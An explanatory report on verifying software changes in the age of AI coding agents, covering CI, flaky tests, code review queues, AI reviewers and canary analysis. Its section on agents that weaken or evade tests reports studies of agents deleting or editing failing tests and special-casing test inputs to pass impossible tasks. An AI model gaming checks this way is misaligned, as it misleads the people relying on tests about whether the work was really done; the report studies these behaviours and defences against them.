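Checks before merging also cause delay. *The Why, When, What, and How About Predictive Continuous Integration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites data from 67 projects in which 40% of 104,442 continuous integration (CI) runs took more than half an hour. Extra machines can run tests in parallel, but the author of the change still has to wait for the slowest test.

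More tests also mean more false alarms, because some tests are *flaky*, meaning they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on identical code. A test may be flaky because it depends, for example, on a network connection or on the order in which two operations finish. If each of 500 tests wrongly fails once in 1,000 runs, about 39% of sound changes will have at least one false failure.

Teams often respond by rerunning a failed test and blocking the change only if the test fails again. In this example, that reduces false alarms to about one change in 2,000. But some real faults are also intermittent, and rerunning lets more of them through. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, a single run stops it in 50% of cases, while the rerun rule stops it in only 25%.

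#### Choosing which tests to run

*Test selection* reduces all three costs by running only the tests that seem relevant to a change. One method uses a map of which files depend on which others. A change to the refund function triggers the tests that use that function, directly or through other code, and skips the tests for the search page. Skipping tests this way is safe only if the map is complete, and the map may leave out a settings file the program reads while running, or a database that two features share. The method also saves little when someone edits a basic function on which nearly everything depends.

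Another method uses the results of past changes to estimate which tests are likely to fail, and runs only those. This can reduce the number of tests even when the change is to a widely used function, but it will sometimes skip the only test that would have failed. Google and Meta had both adopted forms of test selection by the late 2010s.

Teams can run the skipped tests after the merge. The *Harness engineering* article recommends running linters and fast tests before integration, then repeating them afterwards along with the slower checks. A fault that only a slow test can find will then enter the main version before that test runs, so the test is an audit for that fault, even though the team thinks of its whole test suite as a gate.

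Predictive CI goes further and skips whole runs. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, commits that the model predicts will pass merge at once without tests. The system tests them later, together with the next commit that the model predicts will fail. If the batch fails, the system removes commits and retests until it finds the faulty ones. Each wrong prediction of a pass therefore leaves a fault in the main version until a later batch exposes it. The simulation used data from real GitHub projects, but the researchers knew of no project that had used predictive CI in practice.

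### Why maintainers reject code that passes its tests

Tests stop many bad changes. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, examined 326 fixes attempted by AI agents and closed without merging. The two most common reasons were failing tests and another pull request having already solved the problem. Build failures were comparatively rare.

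Passing the tests is still a lower standard than the one maintainers apply. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 pull requests written by AI agents. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to judge whether an agent has fixed a real reported problem. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would not have merged roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests.

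Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the same projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%, and METR adjusted its estimate of the agents' results accordingly. The maintainers' objections to the agents' work included poor style, breaking other code and failing to solve the original problem, so taste alone does not explain the gap.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may differ for current models. On the other hand, METR made the agents' task easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

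More recent evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its tasks and the criteria for an acceptable solution. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required the agent to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The screen showed the same text as if every line had gone through the function, but if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of that warning would be saved. The maintainer's criteria blocked this code, which an ordinary test of the output would pass.

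In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version published in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. A solution scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score for quality. The scores are therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. They also don't measure performance on everyday work, because Cognition chose difficult tasks.

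Some requirements, such as speed, need a different kind of test, because an ordinary test shows only whether a program's answer is right. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 agent-written changes that were meant to improve speed or reduce the use of resources. All 30 had changed a test, and maintainers had merged them all. Eighteen met the researchers' standard for delivering the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. The maintainers had missed these problems too.

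Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests from open-source pull requests sometimes check for one particular solution instead of any correct one. For example, a test may require the exact wording of an error message and fail a change that words it differently. Such failures make a benchmark understate an agent's ability. In a company's CI they are false alarms, and the author may copy an irrelevant detail just to pass the test.

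### When the author controls the tests

An agent often writes both the code and the tests for it. If it has misunderstood the refund rule, it may write a test that expects the shop to refuse a refund on day 30, and the faulty code will pass.

This is more likely if the agent bases the test on code it has already written. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) analysed 5,439 agent-written changes that edited tests. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote all its tests after the last necessary edit to the code. Only 8.7% had a record of a test failing before the fix and passing afterwards. Some of the other tests might also have failed on the old code, but the agents did not show this.

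A CI system can check whether new tests detect a change by running them on the old code, where they should fail. FrontierCode does this automatically. The check works well for bug fixes but proves little for a new feature, because any test that calls a new function will fail where that function does not exist. It also does not suit changes meant to preserve the program's behaviour.

*Mutation testing* works in more cases. A tool or a person deliberately breaks the code and checks that at least one test fails. If someone changed the correct refund function from "up to 30 days" to "fewer than 30" and every test still passed, the team would know that no test covered day 30. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when one agent writes the code and the tests and then judges the result. Agents can help choose where to break the code, but each break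 needs its own copy of the code, since two on the same branch can interfere.

A test can also replace part of the software with a *mock*, a stand-in such as a fake payment service that always replies "refund accepted". Mocks make tests fast and predictable, but a test that uses one is informative only if the mock behaves like the part it replaces. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other authors'.

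#### Agents that weaken or evade tests

An agent may disable or delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a system for controlling coding agents, treats this as a well-documented behavior and a reason to make tests immutable.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat by giving them tests that contradicted the written task. For example, a test might require a function for recognising prime numbers to answer that 7 is not prime. The agents had instructions to follow the written task, so any pass counted as cheating. On a set of tasks from real software projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time. The Claude models of the time mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's used a wider range of tricks. One trick was *special-casing*, which means adding code that checks for the test's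 input and returns the answer needed to pass.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on the benchmark's shorter programming problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. All of the cheating was special-casing, and no agent left an edited test in place. The earlier experiment used software projects, which differ too much from these tasks for the two sets of rates to show a trend.

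Impossible tasks show what an agent may do under pressure, but not how often it does so in normal work. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Pull requests involving an agent added tests more often, and modified or deleted them less often, than human-written ones of similar size in the same project. This counts against the idea that agents routinely remove tests to get their changes merged. But the study did not establish whether agents' edits to tests weakened them, and it left out any changes that reviewers had rejected for weakening tests.

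Protecting the test files stops some forms of cheating but not others. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them, but agents could still special-case them. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer legitimate tasks. Letting agents stop and ask a person for help when a task seemed impossible reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

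Hidden tests may matter most for large changes. *SpecBench* (2026) gave agents visible tests of individual features and withheld tests that combined those features. The gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size.

A team also needs to run the tests where the agent cannot interfere with them. Ghosh's system copied the agent's files after the agent stopped, then ran the tests on that copy in a separate environment. In an ordinary repository, CI can take the existing tests from the main branch instead of the agent's, and the owners can require a person to approve any edit to those tests or to the CI settings.

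A complete ban on changing tests would block legitimate work. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, some tests will have to change along with the code, and somebody has to confirm that the new tests describe what the shop wants.

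## What does review before merging catch, and what does it cost?

Human review before merging is usually when a person judges whether the organisation wants a change, such as the shop's longer refund period. Review also has benefits besides finding faults, and *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025) lists alternative designs, shared knowledge and shared ownership among them. A reviewer of the refund change might point out that the shop already has a function for counting days, so the new one is unnecessary. The reviewer also learns how refunds work and can fix the refund code when the author is away. Research cited in the paper found that information can reach up to 85% of the participating developers after an average of three reviews.

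Some of these benefits depend on timing more than others. A colleague learns as much from reading the change a day after the merge as before it, but an objection to the design is more useful before the merge, because other code may soon depend on that design.

Approval also makes a second person answerable for the change, but it is less clear who that is when machines do the work. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Asked who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and a system merges it automatically, 48% of respondents chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it.

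### Do reviewed changes cause fewer faults?

The best-known evidence comes from open-source projects and predates AI agents. In 2014, McIntosh and colleagues found that parts of a program with a higher share of reviewed changes tended to need fewer fixes after release. Bavota and Russo followed this up in 2015 with *Four Eyes Are Better Than Two*, a study of 87,197 individual commits from three projects. They traced the lines corrected in each bug fix back to the commit that had last changed them, and counted that commit as the cause of the bug.

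In LibreOffice, an office suite, about 6% of unreviewed commits introduced a bug that was later fixed, compared with 3% of reviewed ones. The odds of introducing such a bug were 2.08 times as high without review. If review alone explained this difference, it would have stopped about half of these bugs.

But the projects did not choose commits for review at random. A maintainer in a hurry might skip review, for example, and hurried work may contain more faults anyway. Commit size does not explain the LibreOffice result, because the reviewed commits were slightly larger. The tracing method can also link a fault to the wrong commit, since a fix may alter a line that was correct when written.

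More thorough review had a weaker association with quality. In two of the three projects, commits that caused bugs had slightly fewer reviewers, but the number of comments made no clear difference in any of them. In 2020, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* still treated the effect of review on quality as an open question and set out to replicate an earlier result.

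### How the wait grows

Developers spend 10–20% of their working time on review, according to studies that Heander and colleagues cite. At Google, the median time between submitting a change and having it accepted was under four hours. Heander and colleagues also cite a 2023 report by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, in which teams with faster reviews had up to 50% higher delivery performance. Those teams may also be better organised in other ways, so faster review may not be the cause.

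A simple model from queueing theory shows how the wait depends on the reviewer's workload. Suppose that changes arrive at random, reading times vary widely around an average, and one reviewer reads the changes in order of arrival. If *u* is the share of the reviewer's reviewing time that is in use, the average wait before reading starts is:

**waiting time = reading time × *u*/(1 − *u*)**

In this model, the chance that the reviewer has *n* changes on hand is (1 − *u*)*u*ⁿ, which gives an average of *u*/(1 − *u*) changes. A new change has to wait for all of them. One that the reviewer has already started adds as much to the expected wait as one not yet started, because the model assumes that the time already spent on a change doesn't affect how much is likely to remain.

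The table applies this to a reviewer who sets aside two hours a day and takes an average of 30 minutes to read a change.

| Reviewing time in use | Changes arriving per day | Wait, in reading times | Wait, in working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 9 | 2.25 |
| 95% | 3.8 | 19 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 3.96 | 99 | 24.75 |

A 19% increase, from 3.2 to 3.8 changes a day, lengthens the wait from one day to nearly five. With a 25% increase, to 4 a day, changes arrive as fast as the reviewer can read them, and the queue keeps growing. Changes wait less when several reviewers share a queue at the same workload, and reviewers can work extra hours in a busy week, but waits still rise steeply as the reviewers' spare time runs out.

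AI agents can increase the review workload by producing more changes and longer ones. In the LeadDev survey, half of the respondents said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown larger. Much smaller increases would cause trouble. If a reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 10% more changes that each take 8% longer to read will raise that to 95%.

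### Why busy reviewers stop reading

Skimming can shorten the queue a great deal. If the reviewer who is using 95% of the available reviewing time spends 15 minutes on each change instead of 30, that share drops to 47.5%, and the average wait falls from 9.5 hours of reviewing time to about 14 minutes. People who submit changes notice the shorter wait at once, but any faults the reviewer now misses may take weeks to appear.

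The LeadDev survey suggests that some reviewers approve code they don't fully understand. In it, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Vercel has counted approvals without comments in its own repository, but such an approval may follow a careful reading or no reading at all.

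Studies of GitHub records give conflicting estimates of the share of merged agent-written changes that no human reviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that this share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 agent-written changes merged in May and June 2026.

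The definition of a reviewer may explain part of the gap. Amplifying did not count the author of the pull request as a reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written changes had been examined only by the developer who gave the agent its task. They also found that counting this developer as an independent reviewer could reverse the comparison with human-written changes. The developer can spot code that departs from the request, but is less likely to notice a mistake in the request itself.

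### How AI review works

An AI reviewer is a language model that receives a change, usually with its description, and returns a list of possible faults. Some reviewers also approve or reject the change. The simplest receive only the changed lines, while others can search the whole repository and run code. In the refund example, a reviewer with this access might find the shop's policy page and detect that customers can still ask for a refund on day 30.

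OpenAI and Anthropic both use AI review on their own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's reviewer. They found that giving the model access to the repository and letting it run code helped it catch more critical faults and raise fewer false alarms. They estimate the value of a comment as:

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

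Suppose a correct comment saves $50, checking any comment takes $10 of the author's time, and a false alarm costs another $20 in lost time and trust. A comment with a 70% chance of being correct is worth $35 − $10 − $6 = $19. At 30%, it is worth −$9, so the reviewer should not post it. OpenAI therefore accepted that its reviewer would miss some faults to make its comments more reliable.

Many AI reviewers still comment too much on the wrong things. In *From Code Review to Code Critique*, Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026) report that Meta's existing AI tools focused on style and commented too little on correctness, security and performance, which human reviewers considered more important. Asking a model to be more thorough may not help, since elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code even more, according to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026).

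Maddila and colleagues built a system that uses the developer's conversation with the coding agent to infer what the developer wanted, separately summarises what the code does, and compares the two. It can flag a feature nobody requested, which the project's tests may miss. It also ranks the parts of a change that most need a person's attention. This could help an overloaded reviewer more than another list of comments, provided that the ranking does not cause the reviewer to miss a serious fault.

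#### What happens to the comments

Developers act on many AI review comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,086 comments in open-source Python projects and counted about 71% as useful, mostly because a person had marked the discussion as resolved. When developers replied to a comment but left it unresolved, the most common reasons were that the suggestion was wrong or the design was intentional. At OpenAI, authors changed the code after 53% of the AI reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests, and after 46% of those on pull requests written entirely by its coding agent, Codex.

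These rates do not show how many faults the reviewer found. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that someone can close a discussion or apply a suggested edit without repairing the problem. The rates also leave out any faults that the AI reviewer missed.

#### How many faults it misses

Shen, Zhang and Wang measured missed faults directly in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026). They used 90 changes that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Three Claude models reviewed each change at different effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The models could read the repository and run tests.

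| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped every model, but even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong changes. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 changes without using any of its reasoning steps, and 6 of them were wrong.

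The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have checked for something that was not in the problem report, so accepting them may have been reasonable. All 55 were also difficult cases, since the original tests had missed every fault. Two of the researchers work for a company whose product uses AI review as a gate, so a poor result was not in the company's commercial interest.

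The value of a review that can block merging depends heavily on how many changes are faulty. At the catch and false-alarm rates for Opus on high effort, if 167 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the review will stop about 91 of them and block about 48 sound ones. If only 20 are faulty, it will stop about 11 of them and block about 56 sound ones. Each review costs 12 cents, so almost all of the burden is the time authors spend on false alarms.

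### When author and reviewer are the same model

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. A model that misreads the refund rule when it writes the function may misread it again in review. Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation but doesn't change how the model tends to interpret such rules. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves, and that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If that trend has continued, using another company's model as the reviewer will help less than it once did.

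*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether adding a review by a different model catches more errors. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-generated work, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews in fresh sessions by the model that had apparently written the work found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by GPT-5.4, from another company, raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from using a different model. Song could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were accurate.

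An experiment in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the reviewer's ability matters a lot. One model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and a reviewer could then rewrite each solution without running it.

| Author | Correct without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
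| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work considerably, but Claude improved it more. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke more solutions than it repaired. So a team that picks a weaker reviewer just because it comes from a different company could make its code worse, at least if it lets the reviewer edit the code. These results come from contest problems, which are much more self-contained than changes to a large product.

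Other evidence also suggests that a model can catch its own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) showed models 89 pieces of their own code with security flaws that a mathematical solver had confirmed, and the models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable. However, the models were asked specifically about security, and every sample was vulnerable, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored perfectly. Review by a second company's model does not guarantee a benefit either. In *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), cross-company review did not change whether the code passed hidden tests in any of 40 completed runs on 12 real software issues.

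For a team choosing a second check, this evidence favours a capable reviewer that works in a fresh session and has access to the repository and the original requirements. Using a different model as well is a reasonable precaution, but the team should measure how many problems it catches that the first reviewer missed.

### How often do agent-written changes fail after merging?

The most direct evidence comes from repository records. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (*Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026) followed merged changes in popular open-source projects for 30 days, looking for later fixes to the same files. They used a language model to judge whether each fix repaired the earlier change. A person who rechecked a sample of the confirmed fixes agreed with the model in 90% of cases.

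Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agent-written changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of the human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. The changes date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so newer agents may do better or worse. The method also misses faults that took longer than 30 days to fix or that nobody noticed.

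This study also found that, across all projects, agent-written changes that later needed a fix had received slightly shorter reviews, with less review activity, such as comments. Within individual projects, however, a change with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, while the length of the review made no clear difference. The likely reason for the higher odds is that difficult changes attract more discussion and also contain more faults. We therefore cannot tell from this study how many faults the reviewers prevented.

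Other measures of failure are also imperfect. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that a team may revert a change because it has redesigned a feature, so a revert does not always mean a fault. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran a code-quality scanner on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that merging was not a reliable sign of quality. But scanner warnings flag only potential problems, many of which never affect a user.

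#### Company telemetry

Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, collected data that the tools of 22,000 developers recorded automatically. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports the results. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the median duration of reviews rose by 441.5%, and merges with no review rose by 31.3%.

Osmani concludes that reviewers could not keep up. That fits the queue model, but the figures do not prove it. They cover whole teams, which may have changed in other ways as they adopted AI. They also do not separate incidents caused by agent-written changes from the rest, or show whether the changes that caused incidents had been reviewed.

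#### Opinion surveys

Surveys record what people believe about failures, and several come from companies that sell a remedy. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* summarises a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Engineering leaders rated AI-generated code above their own staff's at review, but they also reported more production incidents over the past year. If they are right, reviewers may be overrating tidy code.

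*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 leaders at large companies by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Of those leaders, 81% said their organisation had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. This is not a failure rate, because a company with one incident in 100,000 changes counts the same as one with dozens.

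Neither survey links the review of a particular change to whether that change later failed, and DORA's 2023 figure measures delivery speed. Many companies could not make this link from their own records either, since only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track faults that reach production.

### Amazon's senior sign-off

In March 2026, Amazon responded to a series of outages by adding more human review. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, says that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. An internal briefing had linked AI-assisted changes to a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each could affect many systems or customers.

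Amazon disputed that explanation. A spokesperson told IT Brew (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*) that only one of the incidents was related to AI, none involved AI-generated code, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, was not involved. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. An AI tool can contribute to an outage without writing code, for example by giving an engineer bad advice, but that would explain one incident rather than a trend.

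The best argument for the rule is that a senior engineer may know things about the live system that neither the author nor the AI can see in the code. Only 18% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's blast radius. When faults are very expensive, the approval can be worthwhile even if it catches few of them. Suppose it takes 30 minutes of a senior engineer's time, costing $75, and catches half of the faults that ordinary review missed. If each of those faults would cost $500,000, the rule pays for itself when more than about one change in 3,300 has such a fault after ordinary review. The rule also gives a company some protection while it builds better automatic checks.

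The argument against the rule is that it selects changes by how people wrote them instead of by the harm they could do. If a fault would cost only $2,000, more than one change in 13 would have to contain a missed fault to justify the same $75, even without counting the delay. A dangerous change that a junior engineer writes by hand needs no senior approval. Engineers can also avoid the rule by not mentioning that they used AI. If Amazon's reply is accurate, requiring approval for AI-written code would not have prevented any of the outages.

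The rule could also overload the people it relies on. Suppose a senior engineer has two hours a day for reviews, each review takes 30 minutes, and 2.4 changes arrive a day. Adding 1.4 changes a day raises the share of that time spent reviewing from 60% to 95%, and the average wait from less than half a day to nearly five days. The engineer will then be under pressure to approve changes without reading them properly, which defeats the purpose of asking for someone experienced.

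The rule is therefore easier to defend as a temporary measure for systems where a fault could do great harm than as a permanent requirement for every AI-assisted change. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payments, access rules and database structures should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote them. Gill has a commercial interest in this advice because CodeRabbit sells AI review for the remaining changes, but following it would let engineers spend their limited time on the code where their expertise is most needed.

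## How are faulty changes found after they take effect?

The table lists the main ways of finding a fault that got past the tests and the reviewer, roughly from fastest to slowest. The times are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Method | Usual time to detection | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after merging | Minutes to hours | Anything the tests do not cover |
| Canary comparison | Minutes on a busy service, weeks on a quiet one | Rare faults, and faults that leave the measured quantities unchanged |
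| Monitoring and alerts | Minutes for a crash | Wrong results that look like normal operation |
| User reports | Days to weeks | Faults that users cannot notice, such as a silent leak of their data |
| Deferred human review | Hours to days, if someone does it | Faults that are hard to see in the code |
| Periodic audit | Weeks to months | Faults in changes outside the sample |

### Tests after merging

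Google runs many of its tests only after a change is merged, because running every test beforehand would be too slow and costly. The company has relied on testing after merging since the early 2000s, even for its most important software, according to *SafeRevert*, a Google paper.

These tests run in cycles, and each cycle covers all the changes merged since the last one, so longer cycles mean slower detection. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* describes extra cycles in which a machine-learning model picks the tests most likely to have started failing. In three months of Google's data, with about 20,000 distinct breakages, the median time to detect a new one fell from 107 minutes to 37. Other developers may build on the broken version before a breakage is detected, but customers are safe if deployment waits for the results.

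Tests that rarely fail can run later. Google now runs its software on more than one type of processor, which requires extra tests. According to *Taming the Variants*, it leaves some of these tests until a late stage before release, when fewer than 0.1% of them fail.

Developers can also miss a fault that a test has detected, because they learn to dismiss failures from flaky tests. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023) studied this problem in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Tools that predict which tests are flaky labelled about 76% of the failures caused by real faults as flaky. Tools that judged each failure separately still mislabelled about 20% of them.

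### Finding the guilty change

If a test passed at noon and failed at two o'clock, any change merged in between may have caused the failure. The usual way to find the faulty change is *bisection*. With 1,000 candidates, an engineer or a program first tests the version that includes only the first 500. If the test fails, the faulty change is among those 500. Otherwise, it is among the later 500. Each run halves the number of candidates, so ten runs are enough.

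A flaky test can make a binary search identify the wrong change, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half of the versions. Suppose a test wrongly fails on 10% of sound versions, and five of the search's ten runs are on sound versions. The chance that all five results are correct is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the search identifies the wrong change 41% of the time. Counting a version as broken only if the test fails twice reduces this to about 5%, but takes about 16 runs instead of ten.

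*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to handle noisy test results with less computation. The method uses what is already known about each change to estimate the probability that it caused the breakage, then updates the probabilities after each test run. A single surprising result therefore shifts the probabilities without ruling out half of the candidates. On more than 13,000 test breakages at Google, the method was more accurate than ordinary bisection.

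Bisection also works for a fault that a customer reports, once someone has written a test that reproduces it. But the faulty change has to be among the changes searched. A search of the code merged on the day of Google's 2025 outage would have missed the faulty code, which was already two weeks old.

### Canary comparison

A team evaluates a canary by comparing it with the *control*, the rest of the service, which still runs the old version. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, comparing the two at the same time is more reliable than comparing the service before and after a release, because traffic differs between a Sunday and a Monday even when the code stays the same.

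The team must also record errors separately for each version. If a canary receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests, the error rate for the whole service rises by only 1 percentage point, which is easy to mistake for noise.

#### How many requests does a canary need?

Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail, and a new version doubles this to 0.2%. Failures vary by chance, so the team needs enough requests to tell a real rise from bad luck. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the *significance level*) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (the *power*). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, each group needs about this many requests:

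***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²**

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With error rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the result is 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 requests per group. At that size, the control group would have about 24 failures and the canary group about 47.

Halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the data needed to detect it. The table compares a busy service that sends each group 50 requests a second with a quiet one that sends each group 500 a day.

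| Canary's error rate (control 0.1%) | Requests needed in each group | Busy service | Quiet service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,100 | 21 seconds | 2 days |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 8 minutes | 47 days |
| 0.11% | 1.6 million | 9 hours | 9 years |
| 0.101% | 160 million | 36 days | More than 800 years |

A service with little traffic can do little to shorten the time a canary needs to reveal a fault. If it gets 10,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them to the canary, using all the remaining traffic as the control reduces the number of requests the canary needs to about 16,000, which still takes a month to collect. Splitting the traffic in half shortens the test to under five days, but half of the users then get the faulty version.

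Frequent deployment leaves less time for each canary. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can contaminate each other's results. A team that follows this advice and deploys 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each one.

In the last row of the table, the fault breaks one extra request in 100,000, and those failures could be every request from one small customer. A team that tracked this customer's error rate separately would notice the fault after a handful of requests. However, a team that makes hundreds of such comparisons will also get more false alarms, unless it requires stronger evidence from each.

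The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If one phone retries a failing request 50 times, the team learns about only one phone, so real canaries often need more traffic than the formula gives.

#### Looking too early, and looking only at averages

Engineers want to stop a bad canary quickly, so they keep checking the results. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) found developers at Netflix doing this with statistical tests designed to be run only once. Each extra check is another chance for a false alarm, and with ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

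The researchers instead used *sequential tests*, which keep the false-alarm rate at its chosen level no matter how often anyone checks the results. The test can then end the canary almost immediately if a fault is severe, or keep collecting data if it is mild.

Netflix also compared the whole range of results, because an average can hide a fault. It measures how long a video takes to start after a viewer presses play. A new version might leave the average unchanged while a few viewers, perhaps those whose connections were already slow, wait much longer.

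There is less evidence of how many incidents canaries prevent. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, an article promoting a canary tool that Google helped to build, reports that the navigation app company Waze estimates canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents. At CloudKitchens, more than 80% of service releases go through a canary. Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* gives the growth of AI-written code as a reason for this, although the company had not yet seen quality fall.

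### Monitoring and alerts

Once a release reaches everyone, no control group remains, so the team has to compare the service with a fixed limit or with its own past performance. For example, an alert might call an engineer if more than 1% of requests fail for five minutes. This works well for crashes and can also expose faults that appear only under heavy load, which a canary run at a quiet hour would miss.

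Alerts work poorly for the refund fault described earlier, in which a shop refuses customers who ask on the 30th day, because the server gives the wrong answer promptly and without failing.

The shop could monitor how often it refuses refunds. Suppose it normally refuses 10% of requests and the fault raises this to 10.5%. By the same formula, detecting the rise takes about 58,000 requests before the change and as many after it. At 200 requests a day, each period would last more than nine months, and other factors, such as Christmas returns, would also affect the refusal rate in that time.

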